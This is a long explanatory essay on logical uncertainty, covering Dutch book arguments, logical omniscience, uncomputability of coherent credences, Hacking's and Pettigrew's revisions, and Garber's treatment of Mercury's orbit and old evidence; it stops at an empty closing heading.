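# Logical Uncertainty versus Epistemic Uncertainty: Why Missing Computation Is a Different Problem from Missing Data

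## What is the difference between missing data and missing computation?

Logical uncertainty is doubt about what follows from things a reasoner already knows. Someone who knows arithmetic may be unsure whether a particular forty-digit number is prime, and could settle the question by calculating, without learning any new fact about the world. Empirical uncertainty comes from a missing observation, as when a card is face down on a table. Probability theory gives a well-developed account of empirical uncertainty, but its standard form assumes a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that its knowledge supports. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience, and no person or machine meets it. Researchers on logical uncertainty study what bounded reasoners, those with limited time, memory or computing power, should believe about conclusions they have not yet reached.

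*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. A reasoner can know exactly which program the computer runs and still not know what it will output. The input may depend on a coin toss the reasoner did not see, and thinking cannot reveal how the coin landed, so someone has to look. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, which the reasoner has never calculated. The definition of pi already fixes that digit, so a reasoner who knows the definition can work out the answer without observing anything else, given enough time and paper.

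### The unlimited-computation test

Empirical and logical doubt can be told apart by considering what would happen if the reasoner had unlimited computation but no new observations. If it would be just as unsure, the doubt is empirical. If the doubt would vanish, it is logical, and if it would only shrink, it is a mixture of the two. The strength of the doubt does not distinguish them, since a sensible person might give even odds on both the coin and the digit.

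In a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe a black box with one input chute and two output chutes. A ball dropped into the box rolls through a contraption and comes out of one of the two output chutes. A reasoner who does not know which contraption is inside has an empirical uncertainty, which unlimited computation would not resolve. A second reasoner might have the full blueprint and understand every lever, but still not know where the ball will come out because tracing its path takes too long. With unlimited computation, this reasoner could work out the answer. The report's abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New report*, gives a software version in which the reasoner knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs.

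A poker player faces both kinds of uncertainty. The player has to see the opponent's cards to know what they are, but can work out from the rules which hands those cards could make. Suppose a player in Texas hold 'em holds two cards and can see three more on the table. The opponent may have any of 1,081 pairs, and for each pair there are 990 ways to deal the last two shared cards. If every deal is equally likely, the player's chance of winning is exactly the fraction of these 1,070,190 cases in which the player wins. A computer can count those cases quickly, but a person at the table has to estimate, and is therefore logically uncertain about a number that measures empirical uncertainty.

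Practical reasoning usually involves both kinds of uncertainty, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge before they set the empirical part aside. A small change to their computer example shows how one kind can depend on the other. Suppose the coin decides which digit of pi the program examines, the 87,653rd on heads and the 87,654th on tails. Unlimited computation would reveal the parity of both digits. If the parities match, the coin doesn't affect the output and no uncertainty remains, but if they differ, the output depends on the coin. Until the reasoner has done some of the calculation, it cannot tell whether looking at the coin would help.

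### Two uses of the word "epistemic"

Many writers call empirical uncertainty "epistemic", which causes confusion because the word also has a wider use, covering any uncertainty that is not due to chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty is presumed to be an irreducible part of the phenomenon, while epistemic uncertainty has to do with what the reasoner knows. Uncertainty about an uncomputed digit of pi is epistemic in this wider sense, because the digit is not random and the reasoner lacks the answer.

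Researchers who study numerical calculation use "epistemic" in this way. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) argue in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* that it makes sense to assign probabilities to the solution of a system of linear equations even when every coefficient is known. Their reason is that probability theory does not depend on randomness and also applies to uncertainty that arises "solely from missing information". *Probability Measures for Numerical Solutions of Differential Equations* (2015) also uses "epistemic" for the uncertainty that a computer introduces when it approximates the solution of an equation.

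The narrow use is common in machine learning, where epistemic uncertainty often means uncertainty about a model's parameters, which more training data would reduce. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) reports that assumption and observes that the terms have no precise definition, because it is unclear what counts as knowledge and what counts as reducible. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) includes improved modelling and better theory as remedies alongside data, but not further computation on a fixed model and fixed data. Whether logical uncertainty is a kind of epistemic uncertainty or distinct from it therefore depends on which sense a writer has in mind. To avoid this ambiguity, the rest of this report uses "empirical uncertainty", the term Garrabrant and colleagues prefer, for doubt due to missing data.

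The same event can involve chance, missing data or missing computation, depending on the model in use and what the reasoner has already measured. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters* gives the example of a coin toss, which most people treat as pure chance. Anyone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance, so uncertainty that is aleatoric in one model may be epistemic in another. Now suppose a camera has recorded the coin's height, speed and spin precisely enough to determine how it will land, but nobody has yet solved the equations of motion. No data are missing, and the remaining uncertainty is logical because it could be removed by computation alone.

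*It's all in your head* (2026) argues that all uncertainty can be treated alike because it depends on the reasoner. Following the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, the paper treats uncertainty as personal and holds that epistemic probability can describe it whether it stems from ignorance or from randomness. That may be right about how to express uncertainty, but it leaves open what would remove it. Someone unsure about the coin in the next room needs to look at it, while someone unsure about the digit of pi needs to calculate it.

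### How far away the answer can be

Knowing that a doubt is logical tells us very little about how to resolve it. In the mildest cases, a method exists but takes too much computation. The 87,653rd digit of pi is such a case for a person with a pencil, though an ordinary laptop can find it almost at once. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, use the googolth digit (position 10^100). The definition of pi determines that digit too, but no computer that anyone could build would be able to calculate every digit up to it.

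Questions are harder when nobody knows a method for answering them. Until November 2026 the standard example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper with it. A machine with enough time could always have listed every possible proof in order of length, but nobody knew whether the list contained a proof of the hypothesis or a refutation. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Volunteers verified it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof as correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes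 a separate check, which found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof used no measurements of the physical world, so the doubt that had lasted 167 years was due to unfinished reasoning.

Doubts of this sort can also shrink without disappearing. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a bound on the gaps between primes that fell well short of proving the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that Zhang's theorem tempted them to put more trust in the conjecture, but they could not say how much more. They treat the lack of a principled answer as part of the problem they set out to solve.

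Some classes of questions have no general method for answering them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop, though individual cases may be easy. A long enough run will show that a program stops if it does. But if it runs forever, a finite run of any length may fail to show this, and the reasoner's axioms may not be enough to prove it. This makes the unlimited-computation test somewhat ambiguous. If "unlimited computation" means any finite amount, some of these doubts would remain, whereas an endless run somehow completed in full would settle whether the program stops.

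The doubt is still logical uncertainty, because it concerns what a fully known program does, and no missing data would help resolve it. But it is a reason to define logical uncertainty as doubt that computation could settle *or reduce*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines the term as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. It makes the related point that any beliefs about logic that a computer can actually produce must leave something out, because the tree of implications grows too large to store.

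### Credences, bets and conditioning

The basic parts of probability theory help explain why these doubts are a problem for it. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The theory spreads credence over a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must hold. Philosophers call them possible worlds when each is a complete way things might be. A statement corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true.

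The axioms of probability constrain how a reasoner may spread its credence over possibilities. For a finite set of possibilities, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states that no credence may be negative, the credences in all the possibilities must add up to 1, and the credence in a statement must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. Credences that obey these rules are coherent. Suppose a reasoner knows that the black box contains one of three machines, A, B or C, and has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in them. Its credence that the machine is either B or C must then be 0.5.

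In a traditional defense of the probability axioms, Frank Ramsey and de Finetti argued that credences should obey them because violations expose a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. The argument assumes that a person with a credence of 0.75 in a statement would willingly pay up to $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the statement is true. If the same person has a credence of 0.30 in the statement's denial, they would also pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the statement is false. The two tickets cost $105 together, and exactly one of them will pay out, so the buyer loses $5 whatever happens.

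The argument has well-known weak points. A confident person may refuse the tickets because they hate gambling, which breaks the assumed link between belief and betting. Even where the link holds, avoiding a sure loss seems to be a practical reason for coherence, and many philosophers want a reason that concerns truth. Some of them argue from accuracy instead, on the grounds that for any incoherent set of credences, another set is closer to the truth in every possible world. The betting argument is still influential, and logical inductors, a proposal for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, rest on a weakened version of it.

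The remaining piece is conditioning, the rule for learning from an observation. Suppose machine A sends the ball to the left chute, while B and C send it to the right. The reasoner drops a ball into the box and it comes out on the right. Conditioning sets the credence in every world the observation excludes, here A, to zero, then multiplies the other credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1. B and C had 0.5 between them, so each doubles, B from 0.3 to 0.6 and C from 0.2 to 0.4. B is still one and a half times as probable as C, as it should be, because the observation gave no reason to favour either.

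The procedure works because the reasoner knew in advance what each machine would do. If it had a blueprint of machine A but had not traced the ball's path through it, it could not tell whether a ball on the right rules A out. Bloom and Demski make the general point that judging how probable some evidence is on a given hypothesis requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. A theory that measures doubt by spreading credence over possible worlds also has no obvious place for doubt about the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi. Anyone can describe a world in which the unseen coin landed the other way up, but it is much less clear what a world would be like in which that digit had a different parity.

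## Why does probability theory leave no room for doubt about a theorem?

Probability theory works well when the reasoner is missing data. Every world the reasoner considers possible is free of contradiction, and with enough observations, credence tends to concentrate on the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads either half the time or three quarters of the time, and a reasoner starts with a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis. A head is 1.5 times as probable if the coin is biased as it is if the coin is fair, and a tail is half as probable, so each head multiplies the odds of bias by 1.5 and each tail halves them. After 100 tosses with 75 heads, the odds of bias are about 480,000 to 1.

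This result holds only if the data can distinguish the hypotheses and the reasoner gave the true hypothesis some credence at the start. *Embedded Agency* calls the second condition realizability. Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only the hypotheses that heads come up a quarter of the time or three quarters of the time. Each head triples the odds of the three-quarters hypothesis and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. In an endless run of tosses, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, and each side's lead eventually exceeds any given size. The reasoner therefore becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis, then of the other, and never settles.

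### Why every theorem gets probability 1

The difficulty with theorems comes from a simple law. Take any two statements A and B such that A implies B. B can be true together with A or without it, so the axioms give

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(not-A and B).

Because A implies B, "A and B" holds in exactly the worlds where A holds, so the first term on the right is P(A). The other term cannot be negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). A reasoner must therefore be at least as confident of a conclusion as of anything that implies it. This is common sense for everyday statements. For example, nobody should think rain in Paris is more likely than rain in France.

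In probability theory, a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is provable, and a provable statement follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, its denial is provable, and by the same argument the claim must have probability 0. Someone who has never calculated the digit might give each of the ten possibilities a credence of 0.1. Those credences add up to 1, but all of them violate the axioms, since the credence is too low for the actual digit and too high for the other nine. The axioms don't indicate which digit is the actual one.

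In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) asks whether it was irrational to be less than certain of Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it, and points out that the first proof Wiles presented in public contained an error. Probability theory also requires equal credences in equivalent statements, since each implies the other. The axiom of choice, the well-ordering theorem and Zorn's lemma are statements about infinite sets that look very different but are equivalent given the usual axioms of set theory. Anyone who accepted those axioms but trusted one of the three statements more than another was incoherent, even before the equivalence was proved.

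The same certainty appears in the probability spaces of mathematics textbooks. A probability space has a set of states and a probability for each event, where an event is a set of states. An uncertain quantity is a function that gives a number for every state. The result of a die roll, for example, is 4 in some states and 5 in others, but pi is a constant, equal to 3.14159265... in every state. The event that the sixth decimal of pi is 2 therefore contains every state and has probability 1, while the event that it is 7 contains no states and has probability 0. Conditioning doesn't change these probabilities, because it only removes states, and pi has the same value in all the remaining ones.

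In such a space, "the sixth decimal of pi is 2" and "1 + 1 = 2" are the same event, so a reasoner cannot assign them different credences.

### Betting on a digit

The British statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. The American statistician Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, gave the problem its best-known statement in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox. Ian Hacking, who answered in the same issue of the journal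 with a weaker set of axioms, judged the difficulty "entirely general", since it affects logical consequence of every kind.

A sensible gambler would often guess the digit instead of calculating it. If naming the right digit wins $10, a blind guess is worth $1, so a calculation that guarantees the prize adds only $9 and isn't worth buying for $50. Probability theory cannot reproduce this reasoning, because a coherent gambler is already certain of the digit and would gain nothing from the calculation. Advice to compute the digit is advice on how to become coherent, and the theory doesn't describe gamblers who are not yet coherent.

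An example from Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (2012), in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?*, suggests that the problem extends beyond pure mathematics to physical events. Draw a circle of radius 1 and the largest square that fits inside it. The square's diagonal is 2, so its area is 2, and the area of the circle is pi. A point chosen at random from the circle therefore lands in the square with probability 2/pi.

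Someone who knows pi only as 3.14159... knows that it lies between 3.14159 and 3.14160, which places the chance between about 0.6366183 and 0.6366203. They cannot tell whether a bet priced at 0.63662 is fair. Suppose the ticket costs $636,620 and pays $1 million if the point lands in the square. As far as this person can tell, the ticket could be worth anywhere from $636,618.28 to $636,620.31. Learning the sixth decimal of pi would settle the question. It is 2, so pi is at least 3.141592, the ticket is worth no more than $636,619.90, and the buyer is overpaying.

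This person knows everything relevant about how the point is chosen. Sampling many points would also narrow the range, but far more slowly than arithmetic. Doubt about a decimal of pi has become doubt about the chance of a physical event, and the same can happen wherever a probability has to be calculated.

### What Bayes' rule takes for granted

Missing calculations also interfere with learning from data, as they did for the reasoner with the untraced blueprint. Suppose the hidden shape inside the circle is either the square or an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle, and a random point lands inside the hidden shape. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the square by the chance of this result if the shape is the square, divided by the chance if it is the triangle. These chances are about 0.637 and 0.413, which gives a ratio of 1.54. Ten such results in a row would multiply the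 odds by about 75.

Those figures come from geometry, and observing more points does not supply them directly. A reasoner who has not worked out the triangle's area may see that the square is bigger and that the evidence favours it, but not how strongly. With a scientific theory, even which way the evidence points may be unclear until someone has done the mathematics. *Embedded Agency* compares this to not knowing where to put the weights on a pair of scales. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Good and the philosopher Clark Glymour with the conclusion that a reasoner must be logically omniscient to satisfy both coherence and Bayes' theorem.

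### A bookmaker who knows one more theorem

The Dutch book argument was meant to show that incoherent credences are a fault in the person who has them. That conclusion is much harder to accept when the credences are incoherent because the person doesn't know a theorem.

Suppose a sealed envelope contains a whole number. On a friend's tip, a bettor has a credence of 0.5 that it is an even perfect number, which is an even number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, like 6 or 28. The bettor has a credence of only 0.3 that the number is triangular, meaning that that number of coins can be arranged in a triangle with rows of one, two, three and so on. Every even perfect number is triangular, but the bettor has never heard of this theorem. A bookmaker who knows it sells the bettor a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the number is even and perfect, and buys a ticket from the bettor for $30 that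 pays $100 if the number is triangular.

The bettor is now $20 down. If the number is even and perfect, it is also triangular, so the bettor collects $100 and pays out $100. If it is triangular but not an even perfect number, the bettor owes another $100. If it is neither, neither bet pays out. The bettor therefore loses at least $20 whatever the number is, and the bookmaker can guarantee this without knowing it.

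Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with noting in 1990 that de Finetti's version of the Dutch book argument leaves a bettor exposed to any bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the bettor does not, so only a logically omniscient bettor is safe.

A bookmaker who has peeked at a coin can also take a bettor's money with certainty, and nobody thinks this makes the bettor irrational. Ignorance of a theorem is treated differently because, in the classical argument, a loss is guaranteed only if it happens in every logically possible world. The bettor wins in a possible world where the coin landed the other way, but there is no possible world where 28 coins fail to make a triangle. From the bettor's side, the cases look much alike, since in both somebody else has information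 the bettor lacks. The argument shows that a bettor ought to know every theorem only if one has already decided that ignorance of a theorem is a fault and ignorance of a coin is not. Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker test.

### Omniscience as an ideal

Many Bayesians accept that the theory requires omniscience and reply that it describes an ideal, which people approach more or less closely. Dogramaci discusses a defence of this view by the philosopher David Christensen, who imagines two people, Kelly and Cherry. Both are confident that anyone near a wild grizzly cub is in danger. Kelly is also confident that she is near one, but Cherry doesn't know that Kelly is. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger. Cherry has made no mistake, because she lacks a fact, but Kelly has failed to put together two things she already believes. If every lapse like Kelly's is a failure of rationality,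 then a person with no such failures would be logically omniscient. This seems to follow because a chain of simple inferences can reach every consequence in ordinary first-order logic, so someone who must make each simple inference must make them all.

Dogramaci thinks this conclusion is too hasty. Kelly ought to draw her conclusion because she has reason to care whether a bear is about to attack her. But most consequences of a person's beliefs interest nobody, and Dogramaci, following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, holds that a good thinker avoids cluttering the mind with them. Christensen also compares ideal rationality with ideal chess, which is a standard even though no grandmaster meets it. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to make a move, while a believer may have no opinion.

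That answer does not help Savage's gambler, who has to bet on the digit and so has good reason to care about it. Dogramaci can reply with another part of Harman's proposal, under which people must believe the consequences that interest them only if those are simple or if they recognise them as consequences. The value of a remote digit of pi is not simple, and the gambler does not recognise it as a consequence, so the gambler has no obligation to believe it. This still gives the gambler no guidance on what credence to have.

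Defenders of the ideal can also appeal to the accuracy argument for coherence. Dogramaci accepts the mathematics but denies that it settles anything about rationality. A person who was certain of Fermat's last theorem in 1950, without a proof, was not justified in that belief, even though it was perfectly accurate.

This seems right, and there is also a more practical objection. Idealising is harmless when it removes something minor, as when a physicist ignores air resistance on a falling steel ball. But someone deciding how far to trust an unproved conjecture is uncertain because their reasoning is unfinished, and a theory that assumes all reasoning is finished can't help them decide.

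### Why no program can compute coherent credences

No computer, however large, could reach this ideal for most of mathematics. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define coherence over a mathematical theory such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Every theorem must have credence 1. Whenever the theory proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the credence that at least one is true must equal the sum of their credences. Sentences that the theory neither proves nor refutes may have credences between 0 and 1. If a computation finishes, its output can be proved in the theory by going through the steps, so a reasoner with coherent credences, who has in effect had unlimited time to think, must be certain of it.

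Suppose a program could calculate coherent credences over Peano arithmetic to any desired accuracy. We could run it on each sentence until its estimate is within 0.1 of the exact value, and put the sentence in a "yes" pile if the estimate is at least 0.5 and in a "no" pile otherwise. Every theorem would go in the "yes" pile because it has credence 1, and every refutable sentence would go in the "no" pile because it has credence 0.

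No program can sort sentences in this way. This is a classical result, which Imamura (2026) applies to question-answering systems in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*. Kurt Gödel's methods can be used to write a self-referential sentence G that is provably equivalent to "the sorting program puts G in the 'no' pile". If the program does put G in the "no" pile, the theory can prove that it does by retracing the program's steps, so G is a theorem and belongs in the "yes" pile. If the program puts G in the "yes" pile, the theory can prove that instead, which refutes G, so G belongs in the "no" pile. The program gets G wrong either way, so the supposed credences cannot exist.

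The argument shows that no machine, however fast, can compute coherent credences over the whole of a consistent theory that has a computable list of axioms and is rich enough to describe the workings of programs. Some well-known theories are not rich enough. Imamura mentions Presburger arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers under addition alone, and the elementary theory of the real numbers. An algorithm can, in principle, decide every question in each of these theories, so a program could compute coherent credences by finding the answers. A program can also, in principle, find any single digit of pi, so Savage's difficulty about digits is only the amount of computation needed.

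Many writers add a natural-looking condition to the axioms of probability. It requires the credence that every number has some property to be the limit of the credences that the first ten, hundred, thousand and so on all have it. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. A short calculation then confirms it for each even number, so a coherent reasoner gives each finite stretch credence 1. The limit is also 1, so the reasoner must be certain of the conjecture whether or not a proof exists. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that the condition forces a coherent reasoner to give credence 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula of arithmetic can define such credences, so no program can compute them.

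Without the added condition, the credences need only respect what the theory can prove, and the result is milder. No program can compute them even then, but Mercier and colleagues construct some that are computable "in the limit". For each sentence, a program can produce an endless series of revised estimates that eventually settles on the right value. The reasoner never knows how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that, for finite beings, coming this close to computability is no better than falling far short of it.

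A program whose credences converge in the limit can also reason very poorly along the way. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence*, a program could assign arbitrary credences to a claim about a computation until it finished running that computation, then switch to 1 or 0. It could still be perfectly coherent in the limit, but its credences would have been useless while the claim was in doubt.

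Bounded reasoners must therefore work with credences that are incoherent, at least for now. *Embedded Agency* warns that a reasoner can go badly wrong by starting with some computable set of credences and conditioning on each theorem as its proof arrives. No computable distribution agrees with all the consequences of a rich theory, so the starting credences contain no correct hypothesis for the proofs to favour. As with the reasoner who considered two biases for a fair coin, the credences can swing back and forth indefinitely as the proofs come in, even though every proof is sound.

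## Can the result of a calculation be treated as one more observation?

A reasoner who cannot be coherent in the standard sense still needs rules for holding credences and for changing them after learning of a proof. In 1967 Ian Hacking argued that these rules should treat ignorance of mathematics like any other ignorance. He compared two gamblers, one who bets on the products of binary numbers and one who bets on the number of stops on the London Underground. Under standard theory, the first man is incoherent if he is unsure what 1011 times 1101 is, but the second man can be unsure about the stops without being incoherent. Hacking questioned this difference, since each man could settle his question with a pencil or a map but hasn't done so.

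Daniel Garber makes the same comparison with larger numbers in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. He thinks that not knowing the smallest prime above one million (1,000,003) should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

### Possible as far as the bettor knows

Hacking kept the axioms of probability but replaced "logically possible" in them with "not known to be false". Credences still cannot be negative. His first revised axiom requires a person to have credence 1 in any sentence they know is true. The other requires their credence in "A or B" to equal the sum of their credences in A and in B if they know that A and B are not both true. The man betting on products may therefore spread his credence over several answers until he multiplies 1011 by 1101, after which he must be certain that the product is 10001111.

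The answer depends on what counts as knowing something. Ellery Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, explains that Hacking took an examiner's view of knowledge. A candidate may know that p is true, that p implies q, and that this form of inference is valid, yet fail to know q because they never drew the inference. Without this allowance, people would again be logically omniscient, since they would know whatever a chain of simple steps could reach. Hacking also attached credences to sentences rather than propositions, because a person may accept one sentence and doubt a logically equivalent one, even though the two are often thought to express the same proposition.

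The betting argument had to change too, so Hacking considered bets that pay only when someone finds out the answer, and he limited what the opponent may know. A bettor who obeys the revised axioms can still lose money to a bookmaker who knows one more theorem, but an opponent who knows no more than the bettor cannot knowingly guarantee a win. The bookmaker who sold tickets on the sealed envelope relied on the theorem that every even perfect number is triangular, so the customer does not fail this test.

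In practice, people settle some mathematical questions by something very like observation. Eells gives the example of blackjack, in which the house follows a fixed strategy and a player wants to know which of several strategies has the highest expected return. The rules determine the answer, but the mathematics was intractable, so people ran computer simulations and counted the winnings.

### Ruling out worlds by thinking

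In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) extends Hacking's idea from the betting argument to the accuracy argument, and from credences at one moment to changes of credence. In both arguments, credences are faulty if some alternative does better in every possible world. Pettigrew counts only the worlds that a person has not yet ruled out by looking, remembering or reasoning. Someone who has not thought about primes may leave open a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many primes. If an alternative does better only in the worlds that a better-informed person would leave open, someone who leaves more worlds open cannot see this and is not irrational.

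The revised arguments can be illustrated with the envelope bettor, who had a credence of 0.5 that the number was even and perfect and 0.3 that it was triangular. Before learning the theorem, the bettor could leave open all four combinations of the two properties, including an even perfect number that is not triangular. Suppose they gave 0.2 to both properties, 0.3 to only the first, 0.1 to only the second and 0.4 to neither. These add up to 1 and yield the credences of 0.5 and 0.3, so the bettor is coherent by Pettigrew's standard.

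The theorem rules out a number that is perfect but not triangular. The bettor's credences of 0.5 that the number is perfect and 0.3 that it is triangular are now faulty, because credences of 0.4 in both claims would be closer to the truth in each of the three remaining cases, measured by the sum of squared errors. The bettor had no reason to prefer credences of 0.4 earlier, because they would have been further from the truth in the excluded case.

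Pettigrew proves that a plan for changing credences avoids guaranteed losses, and avoids being less accurate than some alternative in every open world, only if it amounts to assigning weights to those worlds and conditioning. With the weights above, the bettor deletes the case with weight 0.3 and divides the remaining weights by 0.7. Credence in a triangular number rises from 0.3 to about 0.43, and credence in a perfect number falls from 0.5 to about 0.29.

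That fall is odd because the bettor's confidence came from a friend's tip, and a theorem about perfect numbers seems to give no reason to distrust the friend. Many people would keep the credence of 0.5 and raise the other to match it, but conditioning cannot produce that result here. Other weights also fit the starting credences, but they all lower the credence in a perfect number to 0.375 or less. In general, deleting the cases where A is true and B is false never raises the credence in A, and it lowers that credence whenever those cases had any weight and A was not already certain.

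A defender of conditioning can reply that the bettor was 70% confident that the number was not triangular, and that this now counts against the tip. The reply is convincing if the bettor had evidence for that confidence, such as a second friend's report that the number was not triangular. It is much less convincing if the 70% only reflected how rare triangular numbers are, since perfect numbers are even rarer.

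Dogramaci uses another part of Hacking's proposal and avoids the forced fall. Under his version of the rule, a person who has considered a claim, or ought to have, must be certain of it if they are in a position to know it. He says "in a position to know" so that people cannot escape the requirement by refusing to believe a proof in front of them. Someone who has no proof of a hard theorem is not in a position to know it, so the rule does not require them to be certain of it.

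Dogramaci adds rules for revising credences by reasoning. If someone considering A and B can know that A is true only if B is, and their credence in B is lower than in A, they must raise their credence in B or lower their credence in A. The envelope bettor may therefore raise their credence in a triangular number to 0.5 and keep their credence in a perfect number the same. But the rule equally permits them to lower their credence in a perfect number to 0.3, and gives no way to choose between the two revisions. Pettigrew's conditioning is more definite once the weights are fixed, but it sometimes rules out the answer that looks most sensible.

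Dogramaci doubts that a theory built on personal possibilities can require anything. He considers a logic student who understands a correct proof and is certain of its premises, but still isn't certain of the conclusion. If the student can say that the conclusion might be false for all they know, a world where it is false is still possible for them, and they have broken no rule. Pettigrew answers that ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate processes. Someone who has derived a formula many times has ruled out the worlds where it is false, and if some lapse leaves them with a credence of 0.5 in it, that credence is irrational. This answer works only if there is a fact about which worlds a person has ruled out, apart from how confident they feel, and Pettigrew leaves open exactly what determines that fact.

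### Mercury's orbit

Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity yields the extra drift, about 43 seconds of arc per century, and scientists have counted this in the theory's favour ever since. In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out that conditioning cannot explain why the drift supports Einstein's theory.

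Call the theory T and the drift E. Einstein was already certain of the drift, so his credence in E was 1. Bayes' rule gives

P(T given E) = P(T) × P(E given T) / P(E).

If P(E) is 1, then P(E given T) is also 1, and the right-hand side is just P(T). Evidence that is already certain therefore cannot raise the probability of a theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Glymour also cited Copernicus, who relied on observations made over many centuries, and Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had already established.

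One response is to ask how confident Einstein would have been in T if he had not known about Mercury's drift, and how much learning about it would then have changed his confidence. Garber thinks something like this may explain why the drift is still good evidence today. But Einstein's confidence actually rose in 1915, and how he would have reasoned without already knowing about the drift doesn't explain that rise. Eells adds that it may be impossible to say what credences a person would have had without the evidence, because they might never have thought of the theory without it.

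Garber argues that Einstein did learn something new in 1915, namely that T entails E. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen this as soon as T was written down, and their initial credence in T would already have taken account of it. Glymour's problem therefore arises from the assumption of omniscience. That assumption also prevents Bayesian theory from describing how physicists learn from observations of planets, so it is not a harmless simplification that affects only mathematics.

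Removing the worlds in which T is true and E is false is not enough to repair the problem, because Einstein was already certain of E and so gave those worlds no credence. Garber found the same fault in a rival proposal, under which someone who learns that T entails E sets their credence in E given T to 1 and then adjusts their other credences to restore coherence. In the Mercury case, the credence in E given T is already 1, so nothing changes. When the evidence is not yet certain, the proposal allows the credence in T to rise, fall or stay the same.

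Garber instead adds "T entails E" to the list of things a reasoner can have a credence in, as a separate sentence with no visible internal structure. Ordinary coherence then places no limits on the credence in it. To give the word "entails" some of its meaning, he requires that

P(T and E and "T entails E") = P(T and "T entails E").

If T is true and T entails E, then E is true. Garber proves that coherent credences can satisfy this condition and still leave almost every entailment uncertain.

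Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in the theory and is certain of Mercury's drift. She thinks that if the theory is true, the calculation has a 0.6 probability of showing that the theory entails the drift, and that if the theory is false, this probability is 0.1. This gives four cases.

| Case | Before the calculation | After finding the entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Theory true, entails the drift | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.6 |
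| Theory true, does not entail it | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0 |
| Theory false, entails the drift | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Theory false, does not entail it | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0 |

The two cases in which the theory entails the drift had a combined credence of 0.2, so conditioning divides each by 0.2, and the physicist's credence in the theory rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If she had found that the theory does not entail the drift, her credence would have fallen to 0.08/0.8, or 0.1. Before the derivation, she had a credence of 0.2 in the first result and 0.8 in the second, so her expected credence in the theory afterward was 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, the same as her credence at the start. Someone about to toss a coin of unknown bias likewise expects, on average, no change in their credences about the bias. In this calculation, the result of a derivation works just like an observation.

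### Where the 0.6 and the 0.1 come from

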